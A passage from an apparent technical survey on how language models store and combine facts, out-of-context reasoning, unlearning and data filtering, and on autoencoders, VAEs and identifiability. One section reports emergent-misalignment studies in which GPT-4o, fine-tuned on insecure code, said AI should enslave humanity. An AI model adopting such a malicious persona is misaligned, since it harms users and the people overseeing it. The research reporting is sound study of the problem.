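Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested for geometric memory with a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length branch out from one root. The model is given a leaf, the last node on a path, and has to produce the whole path from the root to that leaf. The first step is hard because the model has to choose among all the paths, and only the leaf shows which one is right. After that, each node has only one way forward.

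The training data contained every edge of the graph as a separate example, in both directions. It also contained the answers for 75% of the leaves. The team tested the model on the remaining leaves, whose paths it had seen only one edge at a time. In the strictest version, the loss counted only the first step, so the model got no feedback about the nodes in between.

On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, transformers (the architecture behind most language models) predicted the first step for unseen leaves far more often than chance, and in some settings every time. Mamba, an architecture without attention, also succeeded. By contrast, models fail at the original version of the task, which puts a new graph in the prompt each time, even when the graph is tiny. The successes are surprising because the task should be extremely hard to learn with a lookup table if there is no feedback on the intermediate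 steps. The model would have to find the node before the leaf, then the node before that, and so on up to ten times before giving its first answer, and a nearly correct chain of lookups earns no more credit than a completely wrong one.

The models succeed because of how their vectors are arranged. In both architectures, each leaf's vector lay closer to that of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths. The model can therefore pick the root's neighbour most similar to the leaf, which replaces a ten-step search with a single comparison. When the team froze the vectors, leaving only the lookup table to learn, models failed at the task.

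### Why the geometry is a puzzle

A lookup table would fit the edges just as well, so something in training must favour the geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered the usual explanations and rejected them all.

The geometry also appeared in models trained only on single edges, so it can arise without path-finding examples that reward a model for storing the graph as a map. When the team then trained such a model on first steps alone, it did well on unseen paths.

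The models also had enough room to store a table. Their vectors had about 400 numbers each, and according to an earlier theoretical result, a layer of that width can store roughly 400², or 160,000, associations. A path-star graph of 50,000 nodes has only about 50,000 edges. When the team froze the vectors and trained a single layer of the same architecture on small graphs, it learned the table easily.

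The table is also easier to find. On a tiny path-star graph, gradient descent took two steps to reach the table and about a hundred to reach the geometry. In a graph with about as many edges as nodes, storing the table as a list of edges takes at most about twice as much information as storing the geometry as a list of positions. Text is different because the co-occurrence counts behind the circle of months are so redundant that a few eigenmodes can compress them.

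The team's partial explanation comes from a model with one layer of vectors. Even with 100 dimensions, more than the number of nodes, and no penalty on complexity, training settled on a few leading eigenmodes of the graph. By contrast, Saxe and colleagues' networks needed a bottleneck or an early stop to end up with only the strong modes. But this simple model can't hold a separate lookup table, so it can't show why deeper models learn the geometry instead. The transformers' geometry was also less tidy, and the team suspects that the transformers mix the two kinds of memory.

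All of this evidence comes from artificial graphs with one kind of link, which the models saw over and over. Ordinary text has thousands of kinds of relation and mentions many facts only a few times.

### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can infer a fact from evidence scattered across training examples. They fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a smaller data set in which each example gave a little evidence about a hidden fact but none stated it. They then asked the models about that fact without including any of the examples in the prompt. They call the ability to answer such questions inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model has to generalise from many observations, and out-of-context because those observations appeared only in training.

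In the best-known experiment, the hidden facts were the identities of five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers gave each a meaningless name such as "City 50337" and trained the model to predict its distance and direction from known cities. A single distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around the known one. A second distance usually leaves two candidates, and a third rules one of them out. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so a model could not succeed just by learning which ones were close. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that they would not match memorised figures.

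The team fine-tuned ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples each, about 5,000 per city. When the models predicted distances to faraway cities held back from training, their average error was 283 km. They were worse at predicting distances under 2,000 km, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data. When asked directly which city the code name stood for, they gave the right answer 56% of the time. They could also use the answer in other questions, putting 57% probability on a typical local food when the other options were foods from neighbouring countries.

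The other four tasks hid different kinds of fact. The results below are for GPT-3.5.

| Task | Hidden fact | A training example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | Right city named 56% of the time |
| Coins | A coin lands heads 70% of the time | One toss came up heads | Answers of 22 out of 24 models revealed whether their coin had a 70% or an 80% bias |
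| Functions | f(x) is x/3, rounded down | f(19) = 6 | Correct definitions for most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of functions | The rules in use are x − 1 and 3x | 76 gives 75, 45 gives 44, −19 gives −20 | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | 80% average probability on the right values |

The coin task shows most clearly that the models combined evidence from many training examples. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, and each example gave the result of only one toss.

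A model might give a right answer only because it gives that answer often, such as suggesting x + 14 whenever it is asked for a function. For most of the tests, the researchers therefore used a shuffled baseline, which measures how often the model gives the same answer when asked about a different hidden fact. With 19 functions, a model that always picks one of the 19 definitions has an average baseline of 1/19, or about 5%. Performance was above the baseline on every task, but often not by much. When the models had to combine two hidden functions by feeding the output of one into the other, they scored only 6% above it. They also did poorly at defining functions that both multiply and add.

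The team also tried putting the examples in the prompt, a method called in-context learning. GPT-3.5 did worse this way than with fine-tuning on every task, and essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. The comparison favored fine-tuning, which used up to 32,000 examples, while the prompt held at most 200 relevant ones. The researchers had also picked tasks that suited fine-tuning, and they did not let the model reason in writing. But going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt hardly helped. This suggests that the models worked out the hidden facts during training rather than recalling thousands of examples when asked.

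GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris, including its location, so the fine-tuning only had to connect a new name to a place the model could already represent. That is much easier than working out an unfamiliar fact. The function task goes somewhat further, because models also identified rules such as x + 883, which were probably uncommon in their earlier training data. The researchers trained the models through OpenAI's interface and could not examine their internals, so they did not establish how the models did these tasks.

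### Chaining two stored facts

Models fail completely at some combinations that seem easier. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on the birth years of fictional people and on which of them were born in the same year. They then asked it for birth years that followed from two of these facts. The model was right 5% of the time, the same rate as guessing among twenty years. When both facts were in the prompt, it was right every time.

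In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found the same failure in stronger models, including GPT-4o. They invented 693 trios of a person, a spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 trios, training included questions that required both facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For the other 243, training included only the separate facts. The models recalled these facts well and could usually combine them if allowed to write out the steps, but otherwise they did no better than chance.

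The models did succeed when both invented facts appeared in the same training document, or when only one was invented. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. But Hu and colleagues had gained almost nothing from putting the two facts next to each other in training, so the benefit of a shared document may depend on the model or the form of the facts.

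A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to where in the stack a model learns each fact. They trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts and on some questions that combined two of them. It learned to answer new combinations only if the second fact had already served as the second step of some training question. When asked about a single fact, the model found the answer by the fifth layer, and the upper layers only turned it into output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the intermediate item, such as Russ's spouse, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They never learned to do this for facts that appeared only on their own in training. When the team changed the architecture so that the same layers ran twice, the model did much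 better on the combinations it had failed.

This account fits most of Balesni and colleagues' results. None of their 243 test trios appeared in a two-step training question, whereas ordinary text probably uses the fact about Python's creator in many different ways. The account may also explain why the path-star models did so well. They had only one kind of link to learn, so similarity between vectors was enough, while "spouse of" followed by "born in" requires two different lookups.

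More recent models are much better at chaining facts they learned in their original training. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored under 5%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of three-step questions right, but every model was at or near chance on four steps. The Claude and Gemini scores include a boost from meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning and so counted any answer returned with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without returning the reasoning,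 which would have raised its score.

Models can also fail to combine facts when all of them are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three people's birth years and three statements of the form "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. The best models, with eight billion parameters and no training beyond next-word prediction, were right about half the time, compared with a third by guessing. Adding 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of unrelated text removed most of this advantage.

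### From a few examples to a whole character

A model can also use facts from training to explain what it sees later. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots: Pangolin, which answers in German; Albatross, which gives wrong yes-or-no answers; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no conversations with any of them. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in one chatbot's style, as if the model had written the replies itself, and asked for its name. After replies in German, the most obvious of the three habits, it often answered "Pangolin". It mostly failed to name the other two, and seeing replies in Axolotl's style made it less likely to answer "Axolotl".

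Training on narrow examples can also change a model's behaviour far outside them. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary *人工知能* (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

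One reading is that the model inferred a hidden cause of the flawed code, a malicious author, and adopted that character. Similar effects occur with harmless material. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with factually defensible answers that leaned either right or left. Its views on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste then moved in the same direction. Putting five of the examples in a prompt, without any training, caused a much smaller shift in that direction. The model therefore already associated these views with one another, and fine-tuning strengthened the association. This requires combining less evidence than the city task, because a single slanted answer is already some evidence of the author's politics.

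Some of the change may not come from inferring an ideology. Graham and colleagues also scored answers to leading questions for extremism, from 0 to 1. Training on right-leaning economics raised the score from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions that invited hard-right answers, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions that invited hard-left answers. If the model had simply become right-wing, its answers to the second set of questions should not have become more extreme.

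Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, found an even less orderly shift. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, and predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' political answers changed a good deal, but in similar ways and with no clear lean. Their explanations were often incoherent, so the training may have damaged the models or just taught them to express opinions. Without the advance prediction, it would have been easy to read a hidden logic into the changes.

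Researchers do not yet know why narrow training has such broad effects. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, report that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. Experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark paper from November 2026, says the cause is still contested because researchers have supported the rival explanations with different models and data, which makes it impossible to test them against one another.

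### Facts removed from the training data

Treutlein and colleagues ran their experiments because of a safety problem. Developers might try to keep a model from learning something dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen, by deleting every passage that states it. But evidence for the deleted information could remain elsewhere, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory methods, and the model might infer the information from that evidence. Nobody reading the training data would find the information stated there, and the model could use it without writing it down.

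The same problem arises in unlearning, where developers try to make a trained model forget something. If they erase the fact that Clara is Ann's grandmother but leave the facts that Ben is Ann's father and Clara is Ben's mother, the erased fact still follows. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if no set of rules and retained facts implies it, which here requires erasing at least one of the parent links too. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) argues that facts missing from a model's direct answers often remain recoverable in this way, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) looks for the supporting facts that must also be erased. But a model won't necessarily work out every fact that follows logically. Balesni and colleagues' results show that a model can hold both premises and still be unable to draw the conclusion without writing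 out the steps.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, deleted facts from real training text. They took a small model trained on English (572 million parameters) and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They tested 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, by asking the model to pick the right answer from five. Deleting every Persian sentence that contained both the subject and the answer did not fully remove the model's knowledge of these facts. This is only limited evidence that the model inferred them, because a sentence such as "He died in Princeton" would not be deleted if Einstein's name appeared only in the sentence before.

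When the team instead deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject, the model failed in Persian on most of the facts it got right in English. The few successes also depended on the wrong answers offered in the test. When these were random, a model could pick the right answer by loose association, such as matching a Persian name with an Iranian city. Scores were much lower when all the choices were similar.

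Supposedly deleted knowledge can also survive because the deletion was incomplete. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes seemed to have knowledge that was absent from their training data, and that unwanted material often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. Before concluding that a model inferred a fact, researchers need to rule out that the fact was stated in its training data.

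Broader filtering removes much of the indirect evidence along with the direct statements. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that such filtering can keep a model from learning the targeted biological knowledge. Its first filter flagged documents with more than two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the original training documents, for closer inspection.

None of these studies removed a dangerous fact from a model's original training data and then showed that the model could still infer it. Treutlein and colleagues judged in 2024 that the models of the time were unlikely to do so, because realistic cases would need much more complex reasoning. They trained their own models on thousands of examples about each hidden city, all in a similar format and with the same code name. Greenblatt's results show that models have since become better at chaining facts, so the 2024 judgement may no longer hold. But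 Greenblatt's questions used well-known facts and specified which ones to combine, whereas a model reconstructing a deleted fact would have to find the relevant facts itself.

### Connections that are not there

A model that stores facts as positions can also produce false connections. In the five-node chain, B and C are linked and A and C are not, but both pairs have an inner product of 0 (for B and C, 0.62 × 0 = 0). A model that used only this one pattern would therefore either miss the link between B and C or predict a false one between A and C. More dimensions would separate the two pairs. Saxe and colleagues' half-trained network made a similar mistake when it predicted that a salmon can fly to some extent.

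Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that geometric memory may create false associations in this way, and that it may make facts harder to edit or erase because many facts share the same vectors. Checking the training data won't distinguish these false links from true inferred ones, since it contains neither. Whether an inferred link is true depends on the relation. A parent's parent is always a grandparent, but two people who both know Ben may not know each other, and a model that stores acquaintances as positions will still tend to place them close together.

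## Objectives that rebuild the input, and why a good fit does not identify the causes

Word2vec compresses a table of word counts into short vectors that approximately rebuild the table. Many other methods compress the data themselves, such as photographs or laboratory measurements. They reduce each input to a few numbers, rebuild it from those numbers and adjust the model to make the error small.

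### Compress, rebuild, compare

In an autoencoder, an encoder f turns an input x into a list of numbers called the code, and a decoder g turns the code into a reconstruction the same size as x. Training minimises the sum of ‖x − g(f(x))‖² over all the inputs. For a photograph, each term in that sum is the total of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt pixels. A network with a code as long as the input could copy the input, so designers usually make the code much shorter.

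Principal component analysis (PCA), the simplest member of this family, uses only weighted sums to encode and decode. The best code with k numbers gives each input's position along the k directions in which the data vary most. These directions are the top eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which shows how much each pair of measurements varies together.

*Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) explains that an autoencoder that also takes only weighted sums finds the same k-dimensional space as PCA, but not necessarily the same axes. The encoder can mix two numbers in the code without changing the error, as long as the decoder unmixes them. PCA fixes its axes by convention, taking the directions in order of how much the data vary along them. In an autoencoder, a uniform penalty on large weights still leaves the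 axes free to rotate, but a penalty with a different strength for each number in the code singles out PCA's axes.

### Squared error keeps what varies most

Esser and colleagues give an example with two clusters of data, which we can picture as medical scans of healthy and ill patients in equal numbers. The first measurement averages −1 for healthy patients and 1 for ill ones, with a variance of 1 within each group. The second measurement is the scan's brightness, which has a variance of 3 and is unrelated to illness.

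Over all patients, the first measurement has a variance of 2, half of which comes from the gap between the groups. PCA with a one-number code has to drop one of the two measurements. Dropping the first gives an average squared error of 2 and dropping the brightness gives 3, so PCA keeps the brightness. But the first measurement alone would put 84% of patients in the right group, while the brightness would do no better than chance.

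More scans would only make this choice more certain, but changing the units can reverse it. If the clinic records brightness in units twice as large, its variance falls to 0.75 and PCA keeps the measurement that reveals illness instead. Squared error depends on how large a variation is in the chosen units, regardless of whether it matters.

Nonlinear networks have the same weakness. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained autoencoders on pictures of simple shapes. The networks rebuilt the shapes reasonably well on a plain background, but lost them when the backgrounds were random patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*.

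A single code can also miss structure within groups. Esser and colleagues plot two body measurements of three penguin species. The direction of greatest variation across all the birds differs from the main direction within each species, and a one-number code can follow only the overall direction. They therefore train several autoencoders side by side and assign each bird to one of them, so that each species can have its own code.

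Rebuilding images does teach a network a good deal about the objects in them. Masked autoencoders hide parts of an image and learn to fill them in. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) reports that their features gave 70% accuracy at naming the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and 84% after the whole network was trained further with labels. Joint-embedding objectives compare the representations of related inputs without rebuilding the inputs, so they reward the network less for recording the background.

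### Adding noise to the code

An ordinary autoencoder does not constrain the gaps between codes, so a point halfway between two codes may decode to nonsense. The variational autoencoder (VAE), from 2014, fills the gaps by making the code noisy. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread s, and the decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve (Gaussian distribution) with that mean and spread.

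The loss is the reconstruction error plus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's bell curve is from the prior, a fixed bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For one number in the code, with mean μ and spread s, the divergence is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). A mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.6 give a divergence of 0.51. The divergence is zero when the mean is 0 and the spread is 1, but if the encoder outputs these values for every input, the code contains no information about the input. The original VAE uses β = 1, and a variant, the β-VAE, uses a larger β to compress more.

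Many researchers hoped that this pressure would disentangle the data by giving each underlying cause its own number in the code, such as one for an object's size and another for its colour. They reasoned that the separate causes are the most efficient summary of the data. The prior also treats the numbers in the code as independent, as the causes often are.

### Two sets of causes for the same data

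Suppose a picture depends on two independent causes, the size z₁ and the brightness z₂ of an object. Each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. Rotating these two axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

An object one unit larger and one unit brighter than average has z₁ = z₂ = 1, so u = 1.41 and v = 0. The probability density of a pair of causes is

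p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

The joint probability density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on the distance from the centre, which a rotation does not change. In the example, z₁² + z₂² and u² + v² are both 2. So u and v are also independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1.

One program could draw pictures from random values of size and brightness. A second could start from random values of u and v, calculate the size and brightness from them, and draw the same pictures. Each picture has the same probability under both programs, so nobody can tell from the pictures, however many there are, which pair of quantities is the real one. The pairs still differ, because turning up a lamp changes only the brightness z₂ in the first pair but changes both u and v in the second.

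Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is not limited to bell curves. Their theorem covers any list z of two or more independent factors with density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). For every such list, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, mapping the possible values of z onto themselves, for which

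∂fᵢ(w)/∂wⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point w, and

P(z ≤ w) = P(f(z) ≤ w) for every w.

The first condition means that a small change in any one of the original factors changes every new factor, so the two sets are completely entangled. The second means that the new factors have exactly the same distribution as the original ones.

The proof constructs f by converting any distribution into bell curves, rotating them, and converting them back to the original distribution. For example, two factors could be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with (0.9, 0.5) as the starting point.

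1. Replace each factor by the share of cases that lie below it. For evenly spread factors this changes nothing.
2. Replace each share by the point on a bell curve with the same share below it, which gives (1.28, 0).
3. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives (0.91, 0.91).
4. Undo the second and first steps, which gives (0.82, 0.82).

Every step is reversible, and the rotation preserves the bell curves, so the new factors are also independent and evenly spread. Other angles give other such functions, as long as the rotation mixes every factor into every other.

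So if a method finds a representation that separates the factors z, the same data can also be explained by other causes, f(z), which that representation completely entangles. The theorem covers arbitrary data, though, and real-world causes may have some structure that a well-chosen model favours. The same team went on to test whether existing VAEs favour the right causes.

### Twelve thousand models

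Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 VAEs, one for each combination of six penalties meant to encourage disentanglement, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven sets of images. The images were mostly simple ones with known factors, such as shape, size and position, so the team could score how well each model's code separated those factors, using six scoring methods.

The choice of penalty explained 37% of the variation in the scores, and penalty and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting numbers. With a lucky seed, a run with poor settings often scored higher than one with good settings and an unlucky seed. All six objectives were variants of the VAE, so the 37% is weak evidence of how much a very different objective would change the scores.

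The team found no way to pick out the good runs without labels. Neither the reconstruction error nor the KL term tracked the scores consistently. The team also took the settings that scored best on one set of images and used them on another. In the longer 2020 study, which added an eighth set of images, this did at least as well as a random choice in 59.6% of trials. When the scoring method changed too, it did so in 52.7%.

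The scoring methods can rank the same models differently. Two models in the 2020 study looked about equally disentangled to the eye. The first scored 0.66 and the second 0.33 by one method, but they scored 0.77 and 0.94 by another.

The penalties succeeded in making the numbers mostly uncorrelated in the noisy codes that the decoder receives, which is where they directly measured correlation. But researchers usually take the encoder's means as the representation, and with several of the penalties, those means became more correlated as the penalty grew.

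The team also found no reliable sign that a more disentangled code let a later classifier learn from fewer examples. They used one network design, and most of the images were much simpler than ordinary photographs, so other designs or data might do better. Even then, someone without labels would need a way to recognise which runs had worked.

### Information that can identify the causes

A latent variable is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to harmless changes such as relabelling. *DSReg* (2026) calls a representation linearly identifiable if it equals the true factors multiplied by some invertible matrix. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) defines a stronger version, component-wise identifiability. It requires each recovered number to match a single true factor, although the order and scale may differ. The quantities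 u and v identify size and brightness linearly but not component-wise.

The stronger version is easiest to get when the factors do not follow bell curves. If size and brightness are spread evenly between fixed limits, a plot of the two fills a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose edges show the original axes. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the directions in which the data look least like a bell curve, because a mixture of independent quantities tends to look more like one than the quantities themselves do.

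Independent component analysis (ICA) works if the observations are weighted sums of the factors. Without that restriction, the problem becomes ill-posed, according to *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026). Locatello and colleagues' proof shows why, since its first two steps can transform any distribution into a bell curve.

Time order can help even when the factors follow bell curves. Suppose an object's size has a correlation of 0.9 with its size the day before, and its brightness a correlation of only 0.1 with its brightness the day before. Size and brightness are still unrelated at any delay. But today's u and yesterday's v have a correlation of ½(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4, which shows that they are mixtures. If size and brightness had the same day-to-day correlation, the correlation between u and v would be zero, and the order of the pictures would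 not help.

An observed auxiliary variable, such as the season or the hospital where a scan was made, can do the same job if it affects the factors differently. Suppose that size has a variance of 4 and brightness a variance of 1 in summer, and that these are swapped in winter. The covariance of u and v is then ½(4 − 1) = 1.5 in summer and −1.5 in winter. These cancel over the whole year, so someone without the dates would see no correlation.

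*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) credits Hyvärinen and colleagues with showing in 2019 that an auxiliary variable can identify the factors even when the observations depend on them nonlinearly. The factors must be independent given the auxiliary variable, and their distributions must change enough with its value. Khemakhem and colleagues applied the idea to VAEs in 2020. The auxiliary variable can be as simple as a record of which measurements came from the same physical system, as in *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026). Pairs of related examples can serve a similar purpose.

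Interventions give the most direct evidence. If an experimenter turns up the lamp and leaves the object alone, only one true factor changes, but u and v both change. But *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) notes that interventions require some control over how the data arise.

Causes can also influence one another, so they need not be independent. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that, in some of these cases, data from environments whose causal mechanisms differ enough determine exactly which latent variables affect which. This does not fully separate the causes, because a recovered variable may still be mixed with some of the variables related to it.

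### A recent recipe with a plain autoencoder

In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish statistical from structural identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run produces the same representation, apart from simple changes such as rotation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the factors that generated the data. Agreement between runs does not establish this match, because every run could produce u and v.

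They prove that a plain autoencoder followed by ICA comes close to the true factors if the factors are independent and do not follow bell curves, the autoencoder rebuilds the data perfectly, and equal steps in the factors change the data by nearly equal amounts. A white square sliding across a black picture meets the last condition. If the square is ten pixels high, each one-pixel step changes 20 pixels, wherever the square is. A camera that records everything above a certain brightness as pure white does not meet it, because making a bright scene brighter does not change the picture.

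The team tested the recipe on four sets of images. One score, from 0 to 1, measures how far each number in the code reflects only one true factor. The plain autoencoder averaged 0.39 without ICA and 0.65 with it, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE. On the only set of real photographs, which show a robot arm, the recipe scored 0.44 and a VAE with a specialised penalty scored 0.51. Following an earlier study, the team chose the settings using the true labels, so these results do not show how to recognise good runs without labels.

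Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to the code of a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Such images vary with the laboratory equipment and the batch as well as with the biology. They tested whether a classifier could detect a particular genetic change in cells from plates it had not seen. With ICA, the average score over six genes rose from 0.69 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rescaling alone gave 0.72, and rescaling followed by a random rotation gave 0.70.

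The ICA axes were therefore better than random ones, although most of the gain came from the rescaling. The new code was more useful in this test, but nobody knows the true factors behind these cell images, so the test cannot show whether the code found them.

### Structure that the VAE imposes

The VAE's own objective can put structure into a code. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces*, studies this effect in a simplified data set in which every class j consists of copies of a single image aⱼ. Each class occupies a bell-shaped cloud in the space of codes. Divided by β, the loss is

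L = (1/(2βσ²)) · E‖x − g(z)‖² + KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

Here E is the average over the data and the noise, z is the noisy code, g is the decoder, q(z|x) is the encoder's bell curve, and N(0, I) is the prior. A larger σ² reduces the penalty for errors in the rebuilt image.

At each point, the decoder with the lowest squared error outputs an average of the class images, weighted by how likely each class is there. Where two clouds overlap, it produces a blend that matches neither class. The overlap is more expensive when the images differ more, and Kalinin measures this with the coupling

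R = ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖² / (8βσ²)

Consider two equally common classes and a code with one number. The clouds are centred at m and −m and have spread s. At the optimum m² + s² = 1, so the clouds can move apart only by becoming narrower, which raises the KL term. When m is small, the loss is approximately

L ≈ R − (R − ½)m² + (R − R²)m⁴

With R = 0.4, the loss is 0.4 + 0.1m² + 0.24m⁴, which increases as m moves away from 0. The loss is therefore lowest when both clouds are in the same place, and the decoder then outputs the average of the two images for every input. With R = 0.6, the loss is 0.6 − 0.1m² + 0.24m⁴, which decreases at first as m moves away from 0, so the classes separate. The change from overlapping to separate classes happens at R = ½.

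If the squared difference between the two images is 8 and σ² is 1, then R = 1/β. For the same two images, the code keeps the classes separate at β = 1 and merges them at β = 4. A missing distinction in a VAE's code is therefore weak evidence that the data lack it too.

Distances in the code can also mislead. Above the threshold, the squared separation of the clouds, relative to their width, grows only with the logarithm of R, so two classes that look far more different than another pair may be only slightly further apart. A straight path between two classes also crosses a boundary region, which takes up 5–15% of the path's length for R between 10 and 10,000. The blended images in that region may not correspond to anything in nature.

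A VAE's encoder usually adds independent noise to each number in the code. Rotated versions of the code then no longer score equally well on the training objective, so training favors some axes over others. But the favored axes tend to be the directions in which the decoder's output changes most, so a feature that lines up neatly with an axis is not necessarily a separate cause.

Kalinin tested the theory by training real VAEs on handwritten zeros and ones. As β rose from 2 to 16, the centres of the two classes moved together until they were barely separated, as predicted. But the measured boundary between the classes became narrower, whereas the theory predicts a wider one. Kalinin attributes this to the measurement, which used only the encoder's means and left out their spreads. The experiment therefore supports the predicted loss of separation but not the formula for the boundary's width.

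### Rare states and too few dimensions

A model can miss a rare state more easily than a common one. Kalinin's formulas imply that, for a state making up 1% of the data, giving it a separate cloud results in a lower loss once R exceeds about 1.9. But if training starts with the rare state mixed into the common one, small moves away from the mixture increase the loss until R reaches about 12.6. When R is between these values, gradient descent can stay stuck in the mixed solution, even though separating the states would give a lower loss.

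A rare state that does separate gets a smaller share of the prior than its share of the data. At R = 1,000, a class with 5% of the data gets 0.2% of the prior. Someone who generates images by drawing random codes from the prior would see that class about once in 500 images, instead of once in 20.

A rare state can also vanish into the boundary between two common ones. Suppose the common states are a circle and a square, and the rare one is a square with rounded corners. The decoder already produces something similar where it blends the circle into the square, so the model can place the rare state there without giving it a region of its own. If the rare image lies a fraction t of the way along the straight line of blends from one common image to the other, this lowers its reconstruction cost by

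4R · min(t, 1 − t)²

compared with treating it as a copy of the nearer common image. Halfway along, with R = 10, the saving is 10, which is large beside the KL cost of 0.51 in the earlier example.

The rare state may then not be the most likely class at any point in the code, so a scientist who discards every ambiguous point as a meaningless blend would discard it too. The error measure also affects the outcome. When Kalinin blurred the images, the squared mismatch between the rounded square and the closest blend fell from about 19% to 1.7% of the squared distance between the circle and the square. In several cases, the rounded square lost its own region and moved into the boundary.

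Another problem arises when the data have more independent factors than the code has numbers. For example, a single number can record a position on a sheet of paper as the distance along a path that runs back and forth across the sheet. One factor varies along each strand of the path, and the other changes from strand to strand. More strands record the second factor more precisely but take up more of the code. In Kalinin's model, the loss for N strands is A/N² + ln N plus a constant, where A is the second factor's variance divided by 2βσ². The loss is lowest at N = √(2A), so A = 8 gives four strands.

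Folding of this kind makes the code hard to read. Two similar inputs on neighbouring strands can have very different codes, and a property with a single peak in the original factors can have several peaks along the code. Trained networks usually produce less orderly codes. Kalinin trained VAEs with two-number codes on data with three factors, and the VAEs mostly dropped the third factor or mixed it with the others.

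In a VAE trained on rotated digits, the classes 0, 3, 8 and 1 formed nested rings, so the same two latent variables encoded both digit and orientation. Rotating a digit through one full turn moved its encoding twice round its ring. This makes sense for 0, 1 and 8, which look much the same upside down. But the encoding of 3 also went round twice, although a 3 looks different upside down, so the learned shape did not simply follow each digit's symmetry.

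### Predicting a measured property instead

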